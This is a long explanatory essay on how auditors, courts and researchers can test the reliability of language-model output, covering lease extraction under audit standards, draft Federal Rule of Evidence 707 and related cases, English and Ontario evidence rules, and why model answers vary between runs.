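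Checking the report's logic mostly fails when a language model extracts the lease terms. An auditor who reads the prompt "extract the annual rent" learns what the employee wanted, but not how the model handles a lease with a rent-free first quarter. The auditor therefore has to test the extracted terms instead. The parameters still matter, but an auditor can check them only if the company saved them for each run, and a company that pasted its leases into a chat window may have saved nothing.

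An auditor short of time might read only the forty largest leases. AS 1105 allows this, but the auditor cannot project the results to the whole population. If the rows for those forty leases contain no errors, the auditor still has no basis for a statement about the other 1,160. A representative sample would support a conclusion about all the leases, and the sample size needed depends on error rates.

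An appendix to AS 1105 covers the specialists a company uses, such as property valuers. It defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill outside accounting and auditing, so a model does not qualify. A law firm that interprets the leases for the company would qualify, even if its lawyers used a model. The auditor would then assess the firm's skill and its relationship with the company, and evaluate the data, assumptions and methods it used.

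Under the appendix, the more a company can influence its specialist's judgements, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence needs to be. This principle is still useful for models, because a company has great influence over a model through the prompt it writes. For example, an instruction to report "the current term" could lead the model to leave out every renewal option, which would reduce the reported liability even if no one falsified a lease.

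### What the output cannot reveal

A table can omit a whole lease or a single term from a lease. Software can catch some missing leases with an exact check, such as comparing the number of files with the number of rows. If 1,200 files went in and 1,194 rows came out, the company knows to look for six missing leases.

That check cannot reveal a lease that never reached the folder. A regional manager may have signed one and kept it in a drawer. A storage contract without the word "lease" in it may still count as one because it gives the chain sole use of a particular building. The auditor needs a source independent of the folder, such as the bank statements, which show regular payments to landlords. A new shop in a rent-free period would not appear there, so the auditor might also use the insurance policy's list of premises or the addresses on the chain's website.

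Missing terms are harder to find. A blank in the column for renewal options may mean that the lease has none or that the model overlooked it. An auditor who compares every filled cell with the lease can confirm them all and still miss the option. Someone has to read whole leases, preferably before looking at the table, and note every term that belongs in the table. The company can help by having the model write "no option found" instead of leaving a blank. This gives a reviewer a claim to check, but the reviewer still has to read the lease to check it.

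The usual way of choosing which leases to read makes this worse. Auditors often examine every item above a certain recorded value, because a few large items can make up most of the total. With a threshold of $500,000, the auditor would skip the shop whose correct value is $736,000, because the omission reduced its recorded value to $421,000. To look for understatement, the auditor has to choose leases without regard to their recorded amounts, for example at random, and could add leases with many amendments.

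### Controls over a system whose answers vary

American and international standards both let auditors rely on a company's controls, so the chain may prefer that its auditor test the extraction system instead of the table. With ordinary software, this saves a great deal of work. Suppose a payment system blocks any supplier's invoice whose price differs from the order. The auditor tries one invoice that matches and one that does not, and sees the system pay the first and block the second. If the auditor also finds that nobody changed the program without approval and testing, those two trials can support a conclusion about a million invoices. If a clerk compared the prices by hand, the auditor would examine far more invoices, because the clerk might get tired and make mistakes.

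Testing the software with one mismatched invoice is enough because it treats the same input the same way each time, changes only when the company changes it, and compares only two prices.

A language model can fail to meet all three conditions. It may give a different answer when asked a second time, its provider may update it without telling the company, and its answer can depend on every word of a fifty-page lease.

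The company can largely fix the first two problems by switching off the random sampling and keeping a copy of an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own servers. The third remains, because success with one lease is weak evidence of success with another. The model may find the renewal option in the lease for shop 14 but miss it in the lease for shop 15, which might call it a "right to hold over on the terms of schedule 3". If the model misreads one lease in twenty, a test of three randomly chosen leases would find nothing wrong about 86% of the time. The few trials that suffice for the payment system therefore provide little evidence of the model's accuracy, even if its output never varies.

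Variation matters less once the company has a finished table. If the chain ran the model once in March and saved the results, the auditor can test those results directly, even if the model would have answered differently in April. But if the chain signs 150 more leases after the provider has replaced the model, the rows for those leases come from a different system. The auditor cannot assume that findings from the March rows apply to them and should test them as a separate group.

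Rerunning the model can still help an auditor find doubtful rows. If two runs give different rents for the same shop, the auditor has good reason for doubt, and AS 1105 requires an auditor who doubts the reliability of information to do whatever work is needed to resolve the doubt. Agreement between runs does not show that the rent is right, since a model can repeat a mistake.

A more promising approach is to test a control around the model. Each month, ordinary software could compare the rent in the table with the rent that left the bank account and flag any difference above 1%. Because the rule is exact, the auditor can test it just a few times, and it works whatever model did the extraction. But it checks only rent the chain has already paid. It would miss a rent increase due in 2029 or an unused renewal option, and the $315,000 error came from the options. For those terms, the chain would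 need a person to read the leases, or some other source of evidence.

### What the 2026 draft of ISA 500 would change

The IAASB published proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026). The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, summarises the drafts in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The revised standards would apply about 18 months after the IAASB approves the final versions.

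The draft would change the definition of audit evidence so that information counts only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. AS 1105 counts any information that the auditor uses, whether it came from audit procedures or elsewhere. Under the draft, an auditor who filed the chain's lease table without testing it would have no evidence from it.

The auditor would also have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas the current standard requires the auditor only to consider them. The draft names five attributes of reliability, which are accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would decide which of them matter for the purpose of the test, but for the company's own information would still evaluate accuracy and completeness to the extent necessary. The present rule on company information leaves out bias, which matters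 in the lease example because a prompt that drops renewal options produces errors that all make the chain's debts look smaller.

Another new requirement would bring ISA 500 closer to paragraph .10 by having the auditor test the operation of the company's controls over the information, or perform other procedures, to evaluate its reliability. The two sets of rules would still differ on outside information. The draft's guidance treats information that a company obtains externally and processes into its own system as information produced by the entity, whereas the PCAOB covers electronic information from outside the company in a separate paragraph.

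The draft package also removes a sentence from ISA 200 that allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Under the replacement, quoted in the June staff paper for the AUASB, auditors would perform procedures on authenticity where it is significant in the circumstances. They could otherwise treat documents as authentic while staying alert for signs to the contrary. The paper notes that the draft does not require auditors to document how they considered each attribute of reliability. This reduces paperwork, but it could leave an inspector unable to tell whether anyone considered omissions in the lease table.

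The companion draft of ISA 330, on responses to risk, bears directly on the problem of variable systems. The current standard requires some direct testing of every material balance, however low the risk. The draft would drop this requirement and let an auditor rely on tests of controls alone, but only if the risk before considering controls is not towards the higher end of the range, the auditor has not classed it as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. According to the June staff paper, the auditor would then have to test each control every year instead of rotating the tests.

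The chain's auditor might try to use this for ordinary shop leases. Whether the controls reduce the risk enough would then depend on whether they work as consistently in November as in March. The draft's guidance addresses how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls, and the IAASB has asked whether respondents support it. Without that guidance, an auditor could test the extraction on a handful of leases, as for the payment system, and not test the liability directly.

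### Should the standards name the technology?

The draft requirements name no particular technology. The guidance gives examples, and an appendix explains how to apply ISA 500 when auditors use technological tools. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) defends this as the best way to keep the standards robust while technology changes quickly. The PCAOB took a similar view when it wrote paragraph .10A. Its 2024 amendments concern the analysis of electronic information, and the board stated that they do not address specific matters about artificial intelligence.

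The IAASB's experience supports the argument. Its standards use the phrase "automated tools and techniques", and people who commented on an earlier draft of ISA 500 could not tell what the phrase covered. Some asked whether it included a routine calculation in Excel. The new draft uses "technological tools" instead. The board is also writing guides for audit firms on the tools the firms use, and the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that the board's September meeting discussed widening the guides from generative AI to all AI-enabled tools. A requirement that depended on the word "generative" might have become too narrow before it took effect.

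There is also a good argument for more specific rules. Under a rule to "test the controls", each auditor has to work out alone that a language model cannot be tested like a payment system. Some will not notice, and their audits will still look compliant. Stakeholders have asked the IAASB for clearer technology-related terms, and practitioners and academics have raised the need for explicit requirements on when auditors must use technology themselves. The PCAOB added paragraph .10A, which shows that a regulator can find general duties too vague for a particular kind of information. But specific wording does not guarantee good work, because the current ISA 500 already names accuracy and completeness and the IAASB still finds auditors who do not evaluate them in inventory reports.

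Standards could avoid part of this dispute with a requirement that applies to any automated process that may give different results from the same input, or whose success on one item is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. This would cover language models, some older statistical software and future systems with either property, but not the payment system. The guidance in draft ISA 330 on the consistency of automated controls comes close to this, but it is application material, which explains the requirements and does not add to them. The IAASB could move the point into the requirements before it approves the final text, without naming any technology.

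## Reliability of the method, as courts test expert and machine evidence

US federal courts examine how an expert reached an opinion because a judge can seldom check the opinion itself against a record. An auditor can check a doubtful row in the lease table against the lease, but no document records what a business would have earned if a rival had kept its promises. Reliability, in this legal sense, means that the method is sound and was soundly applied to the case. The judge assesses it before the jury hears the opinion.

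### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs opinions that draw on knowledge most people lack. The witness must qualify as an expert through training or experience, and the party calling the witness must show that (a) the specialised knowledge will help the jury, (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

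Suppose the supplier in the contracts lawsuit wants to prove that the manufacturer promised to buy more steel than it could use. An economist multiplies the steel in each product by the number of products the factories can make. This ordinary method would probably satisfy 702(c), but the opinion could fail 702(b) if the economist had production figures for only two months of the year, or 702(d) if the economist took the steel content from the wrong product line.

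In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made judges the gatekeepers for scientific testimony and listed factors for them to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

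A method can do badly on one of the listed factors and still pass. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony from engineers and others who rely mainly on experience.

Many courts nevertheless treated doubts about an expert's data or method as matters for the jury. An amendment in force since December 2023 wrote the preponderance standard into Rule 702, so the party offering the opinion must show the judge that each condition is more likely than not met. This standard is stricter than the one for authenticity. A judge may have to admit a chat log that seems only 40% likely to be genuine, but must exclude an opinion whose method seems only 40% likely to be reliable. If two economists use sound methods and reach opposite conclusions, the jury may hear both.

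### *Matter of Weber* and other experts who used AI

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), heard in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, a beneficiary of a family trust accused the trustee of delaying the sale of a property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert calculated what the trust had lost and used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model, to cross-check the figures. According to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, the expert could not recall the prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it works. The expert also maintained that specialists in trusts generally accept such tools, but cited no publication to support this.

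The judge then asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the answer was that experts should always verify them first.

The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or as the expert had used it, and did not trust the expert's damages figures. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a court should hold a hearing on the evidence's reliability before admitting it. New York still uses the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that specialists in the field generally accept the method. The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges need not follow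 it.

The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, which would rarely change an award. The lack of explanation was a better reason to distrust them, especially since a spreadsheet can do this calculation exactly from the fund's published returns. Copilot's comment on its own reliability deserved little weight, because the judge would have been no better informed by a reply that its calculations were fit for court.

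The expert in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) also used a chatbot as a check, but the federal court allowed the testimony. The case concerned a splitting maul (a heavy axe) whose head had come loose. The expert thought the maker should have pinned the head to the handle instead of relying on adhesive. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that the expert asked ChatGPT about fastening hammer heads only after finishing the report. The court saw "little risk" to the method because the conclusions came from decades of engineering experience and the expert's own analysis. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's agreement did not make the opinion more reliable.

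A court may exclude an expert's testimony even when the expert can explain the tool behind it. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, the court excluded the testimony of a damages expert who had used two commercial tools that score patents. As Dyer and colleagues report, the expert could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. The expert understood the other, which its seller markets as AI-powered, but gave equal weight to all its input factors without showing that each bore on a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the court called a "dubious" indicator.

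Prompts can reveal more about a method than the finished report does. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion that killed three people, the industrial company 3M paid an engineer $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). Opposing lawyers paused the engineer's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) for three hours to collect 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. One of the prompts supplied the title of 404 Media's article, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report, CBS News reports.

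A method is unreliable when the prompt dictates the conclusion, because the same user could have asked for proof that 3M was wholly at fault and probably received an equally fluent report. Nobody could have learned from the report alone that the prompt had done this. The plaintiffs found out because a five-page attachment looked machine-written and they could demand the logs.

Judges have also split over experts whose reports contained fabricated citations. A federal court in Minnesota excluded one such declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*, but another judge allowed such an expert to testify, in a ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The judge reasoned that the expert's opinions otherwise came from a reliable method and that the defence could question the expert about the false sources. The ruling cited the "liberal thrust" of the rules of evidence, a phrase from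 *Daubert* that is in tension with the 2023 amendment.

### A witness who only reads out the answer

All of these cases involved an expert. Suppose instead that the supplier hires no economist, and its sales manager gives a language model the contracts and production records and asks how much steel the manufacturer could have used. The model's answer is 40,000 tonnes a year, though the manufacturer had promised to buy 90,000. An economist who relied on that answer would have to satisfy Rule 702. But the sales manager, like the police officer who repeats ChatGPT's conclusion, offers no personal opinion, so the rule does not clearly apply.

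In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707 for comment. The committee was responding to situations such as a facial recognition match that comes into court through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The draft required "machine-generated evidence" to meet the conditions in Rule 702(a) to (d) if a party offered it without an expert and it would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a mercury thermometer, was exempt.

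Because Rule 707 compares machine output with the testimony of a human witness, it covers less than its name suggests. It would cover the sales manager's steel estimate, because estimating capacity takes expertise. It might not cover the manufacturer's $400 million total, because a clerk could read the minimum payments in the contracts, add them up and testify to the result without being an expert. Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the committee, told worried commenters that the rule does not reach routine compilations of data. When a person compiles the data, the worst errors are usually slips that another reader can find. But a model can misread amendments in the same way in hundreds of contracts, and Rule 707 would not require the party offering the model's total to show how often this happens.

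### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 redraft

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarises 59 of them. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Critics objected most often that "machine-generated" was too broad, because it could include email, and that "simple scientific instruments" was too vague. Many also read the rule as a new way to admit AI evidence without an expert. Capra called this a misconception, because the present rules already make such evidence easier to admit than a human expert's opinion.

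The committee considered a redraft on 7 May 2026.

| Point | Draft of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated evidence" | "Artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 statute |
| Exemption in the text | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Reliability conditions | A reference to Rule 702(a) to (d) | The same conditions, written out |
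| Expert | The text did not require one | Ordinarily required; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the accompanying note | Reasonable notice, as a condition of admission |

Capra had offered three versions. One required an expert to establish reliability, and another also required an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine. Members preferred the version in the table. Under its note, the other proof might consist of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error. Validation here means testing a system on cases with known answers.

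Under the redraft, the expert may never face the jury. Andrea Roth, the law professor who has compared machines to witnesses, pointed out at the meeting that a party could "provide" an expert through an affidavit, a sworn written statement that only the judge would read. The jury would then see the output with nobody to question about it. The other side could still call its own expert or show that the system had given inconsistent answers, as the *Weber* judge did with Copilot. The note also recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. An earlier version included the words "or unreliable".

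### The draft note's questions, applied to a general-purpose model

The redraft's note lists five factors a judge will usually consider. The committee wrote them for all kinds of AI, but they suit a facial recognition system better than a chatbot.

A judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case. This makes sense for facial recognition, because a system trained mostly on white faces may misidentify other people. Developers train general-purpose language models on enormous collections of text and disclose little about how they chose it. Even a full list of the texts would not show whether a model can estimate a factory's use of steel. For that estimate, the prompt and the documents given to the model matter more. If the sales manager forgot to include one factory's records, the estimate would be too low however good the training data were. The 2025 note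 pointed judges to the information "entered into the process or system", but the redraft drops that sentence.

**Validation in similar conditions.** A high score on an economics exam is weak evidence that a model can estimate capacity in the steel industry. The supplier could test the model on twenty manufacturers whose capacity is known, using the same kinds of records and the same prompt, and compare its estimates with their actual capacity. The test would have to use the same version of the model, and it might cost more than hiring an economist. Validation is much cheaper for a narrow task that the model repeats, such as extracting payments from contracts.

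**Records.** The judge should review what the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. As with the auditor's lease table, people can reproduce or audit it only if the user saved the details of each run. In *Weber* the prompt was gone, so nobody could tell whether the expert had asked Copilot the right question.

**Independent evaluation and access.** The note covers whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can use it, for example under a research licence. This addresses forensic software that companies sell mainly to police laboratories. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code of the DNA software used to produce evidence against the defendant.

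Anyone can buy access to popular language models, and many outside researchers test them, but those tests rarely concern the question in the lawsuit. Source code would help less than it did in *Pickett*, because what a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, and no expert could find an error about steel by reading them. The manufacturer would gain more from permission to test the same version, with the same settings, on its own questions. If the provider has retired that version, or the supplier used a private system connected to its own files, the manufacturer may be unable to run those tests.

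**Disclosure.** The opposing party should receive enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind of information a human expert would disclose. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must give a written report with every opinion, the reasons for it and the facts considered. The equivalent for a model would include the full prompt, any hidden instructions, the files supplied and every attempt.

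The attempts matter because the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the model puts the manufacturer's capacity below 50,000 tonnes in only one run out of five. A person who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer, and could show the court only that one. A human expert who asked ten colleagues and quoted only the one who agreed would be doing much the same thing, but the other colleagues could reveal that they had been asked.

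### Systems that nobody can explain

Under the draft note, if no one can explain how a process reaches its results, the judge should usually find that the party offering them has not shown the method to be reliable. That party may overcome this by showing how the system's makers trained it and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The redraft also requires an expert to present this evidence.

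Nobody can yet trace how a large language model arrived at a particular estimate in the detail that an economist would give for their own. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, in a 2024 article excerpted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book, argue that an adequate explanation represents what the system actually did, is understandable to the listener, and is detailed enough to justify the result. A model's account of its own reasoning is usually easy to understand, but it is uncertain whether the account represents what the model did, so it should not count as an explanation of the method.

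Jurs and DeVito conclude that courts should exclude results that an expert cannot trace, because *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method and not just the result. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in a 2025 article that the agenda book also excerpts, would accept satisfactory independent testing in place of traceability. They cite a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which asks whether you would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights without an explanation. But Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

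One of Jurs and DeVito's own examples shows the limits of replacing explanation with testing. Developers trained a system to recognise pictures of horses, and it learned to look for a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. It would pass any test on pictures from the same collection and fail on a horse photographed by anyone else. An explanation would have exposed the flaw, but a test would do so only if the pictures came from elsewhere. The aircraft's 100 flights are reassuring because the next flight will resemble them. When nobody can explain a model, the note's question about similar conditions therefore matters most. An accuracy figure from one kind of document is weak support for using the model on another.

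### The dispute over whether courts need the rule

Supporters of a rule argue that the gap already matters. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders are seeing AI evidence offered without experts. Owens distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people. Roth warned that under the present rules a judge could admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without any test of reliability. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman also supported the rule, and expected judges to handle most disputes through early disclosure instead of holding a hearing in every case. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* because it considers AI outputs similar to expert testimony.

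The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative said the problem has yet to materialise, and argued that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait. In a statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), a witness reported searching the case law in January and finding no attempt to offer the conclusions of generative AI without an expert.

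That search and Owens's account may both be right. The witness looked for generative AI in existing case law, and many criminal cases end in guilty pleas before a judge writes anything about the evidence. Owens's examples also include analytical software that police have used for years, as well as chatbots. The search is therefore better evidence that judges have not yet had to rule on testimony like the sales manager's than that parties never use AI this way. The Justice Department's answer is weaker, because a power to demand an expert does not give the opposing party a right to one.

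Others object that the text might admit too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the published rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union favoured a rule but wanted an expert in every case. It described police officers who testify only that they used a tool as they were trained to, and added that documents cannot be questioned and often come from the company that sells the tool. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which speaks for corporate defendants, also wanted experts to be the default, but under standards separate from Rule 702. Capra replied that courts would then apply one test to a tool when an expert relied on it and a different test to the same tool when no expert did.

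When a court requires an expert to support a language model's output, it isn't obvious which expert to call. An economist can judge whether 40,000 tonnes is plausible but can't explain why the model produced that figure. An engineer who builds models can describe the training but doesn't know the steel industry. The most useful witness would be the person who tested the model on comparable factories, and the manufacturer's lawyer could ask that person how many factories the test covered and who chose them. If the supplier has no such test, an expert can add little except an independent estimate, which would make the model's answer unnecessary.

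### The October session and the state of the project

In May the committee decided not to publish the redraft for a second round of comments and instead added it to the autumn session it had planned on deepfakes. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the agenda of the October 2026 symposium is whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them so they stay workable as the technology changes. Members had particularly wanted advice on how to define artificial intelligence and how parties might show that its conclusions are reliable.

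The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has poor prospects. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles include the burden on trial lawyers, slow rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee revives the rule, it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Jeffrey Bellin, who proposes using hearsay law instead, writes in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Until someone closes the gap, the supplier's economist must defend a method before the judge, but the sales manager may not have to.

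### The presumption about computers in England and Wales

English law once had a stricter rule for computer evidence than for evidence from other machines. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who offered a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Courts have since applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

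The Post Office prosecutions showed how that presumption can harm defendants. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

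The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. The Court of Appeal also criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. But a defendant could displace the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in the records of the Post Office and Fujitsu. The right to challenge a machine's reliability is of little use to someone who cannot examine the machine. The questions about access and disclosure in the American note address this problem.

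The Ministry of Justice opened a review in January 2025 with a call for evidence on software in criminal trials, which suggested leaving routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings outside any reform. Language models would pose a different problem for the presumption that computers work properly. A model that invents a payment term has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it is producing probable text as its makers intended, so proof that it was working properly would establish almost nothing about the payment.

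English courts treat human experts more strictly than computer records. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has told experts to be open about using AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. As in the United States, a court may learn more about a model when an expert uses it than when a party offers its output as a computer record.

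### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's proposals avoid that difference by focusing on the evidence instead of the witness. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes amended rules that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent to the attorney general, with revised text due in November 2026. When a party acknowledges that AI produced all or part of an item, a court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The draft also names unrepresentative samples and unlawful discrimination as forms of bias. If a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI material, it will presume the item inadmissible.

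For the sales manager's estimate, this is simpler than Rule 707 because nobody has to decide whether the estimate resembles expert testimony. It is also less predictable, because a court "may" require the information, while Rule 707 would place a fixed burden on the supplier. The supplier would struggle to produce training data, since providers seldom disclose it and the supplier could not force them to. A judge who insisted on the data would exclude the output of almost every general-purpose model, including one that had passed a good test on comparable factories.

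The committee had the most difficulty with prompts. Peter Lauwers, the appeal judge who chairs it, points out that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues will produce a different result from asking it to compare the employee's lack of productivity. But a lawyer's prompts can reveal strategy, and legal privilege may protect them. The draft therefore leaves disclosure to the judge, who may refuse to admit the evidence if the party keeps the prompts secret.

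Lawyers in Ontario, like those in the United States, disagree about whether special rules are needed. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) fully supports special rules. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reports concern about how the proposed rules would interact with existing guidelines and with a wider overhaul of civil procedure. The overhaul would have parties disclose the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need, instead of everything relevant. A party that ran a model ten times and relied on one answer might then argue that it need not produce the other nine. The power to demand inputs and prompts would matter most then, but the judge would have to know to ask about the other runs.

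## Reproducibility of results that depend on a language model

In *Matter of Weber*, the judge tested whether Copilot's answer was reproducible by asking it the same question on three computers. Scientists also test whether published results are reproducible, but a reproducible result may not be replicable or robust.

Suppose the economists find, using a model's labels for the 5,000 contracts, that exclusivity clauses became more common between 2010 and 2025. Their result is reproducible if another team gets the same result from the same contracts, code, prompt and settings. It is replicable if a new study of the same question reaches a consistent answer, perhaps with other companies' contracts and with lawyers instead of a model. It is robust if it still holds after small changes in method that should make no difference, such as rewording the prompt.

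Not everyone uses "reproduction" and "replication" this way. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, start from the definitions of the ACM, a computing society, in which a reproduction uses the original study's materials and a replication uses materials that the new team builds. They note that repeating a study of a commercial model fits neither definition well, because the model may have changed since the original study.

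Reproducing the economists' result would show that their figures came from the procedure they described. Robustness would show that the trend does not depend on an arbitrary choice of words in the prompt, and replication would show that it is not limited to one company or one model. But the labels could still be wrong, and someone has to read contracts to find such errors. A model that misses the clause in older contracts may miss it on every run and with every version of the prompt, and a new team that used a similar model on other companies' contracts could find the same false trend.

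### Why answers vary with random sampling switched off

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero switches off random sampling, but the answers can still differ from run to run because of the way computers add numbers.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change a language model's answer, because the chip keeps a limited number of digits. If it kept three, it would round 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again give 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,238 and round that to 1,240. A model's score for each possible next piece of text comes from a vast number of such additions, so when two candidates have nearly equal scores, the order can determine which one scores higher. The rest of the answer may then differ too, because the model continues from what it has already written.

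The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a chip can repeat the same calculation 1,000 times with identical results. But the result for one request can change with batch size, because the chip divides the additions differently among its cores. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. The lab rewrote the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of the work, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with the standard software and one with the rewritten version.

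A retail chain that wants its lease extraction to give the same answers every time needs more than its own copy of an open-weight model and a temperature of zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 prompts to one such model from eight senders at once. When the software fixed the order in which it added numbers, all 350 outputs matched those from a server handling one request at a time. With that feature off, the full text varied on 58 of the prompts and the model's conclusion varied on five. Fixing the order made the run take 18% longer, and the outputs still changed with the type of chip.

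Customers of commercial services often cannot set the temperature. Of the 14 services in Suzuki's main experiment, eight rejected a temperature of zero. Another four accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own service rejects the setting for its reasoning models, but that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but does not apply it. A paper may therefore report a temperature of zero when the setting had no effect.

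### How much the same request varies

Suzuki's main experiment resembles work that an auditor might give a model. The models read public documents about blood glucose meters and had to say whether each device met a stated requirement, answering "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine" and quoting their evidence. Suzuki tested seven models, each through two services, such as the developer's own and a cloud company's. Each of the 14 combinations received 70 prompts, with each prompt sent five times on each of two days.

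Twelve of the 14 changed their answer to at least one prompt. On the first day, the number of prompts whose answers changed ranged from 0 to 18 of 70. One requirement was for a study to use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times.

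The quoted evidence changed more often than the answers. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23, so a reviewer who checks a model's quotations might see different evidence on another day. Suzuki measured whether the answers agreed but not whether they were correct. Suzuki's company built the more stable system used for comparison, but that does not explain why the commercial services varied.

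Two runs of the same prompt on Claude Opus 5.5 gave different answers about 8% of the time. At that rate, two runs over the 5,000 contracts would disagree on about 400 of them. These differences might barely affect the economists' total, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they would matter to the parties in a lawsuit over one of those contracts.

### Rewording the question

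Rewording a prompt can change a model's judgments more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model to judge research questions in an astronomy pilot study. Two reruns with an identical setup gave 96.7% and 93.3% agreement on one set of labels, or kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a reworded prompt that meant the same thing, kappa fell to 0.68.

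When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, the figure fell to 0.57. The model never used the code for the category "posed but open". It had evidently been relying on what the names suggested as well as the definitions.

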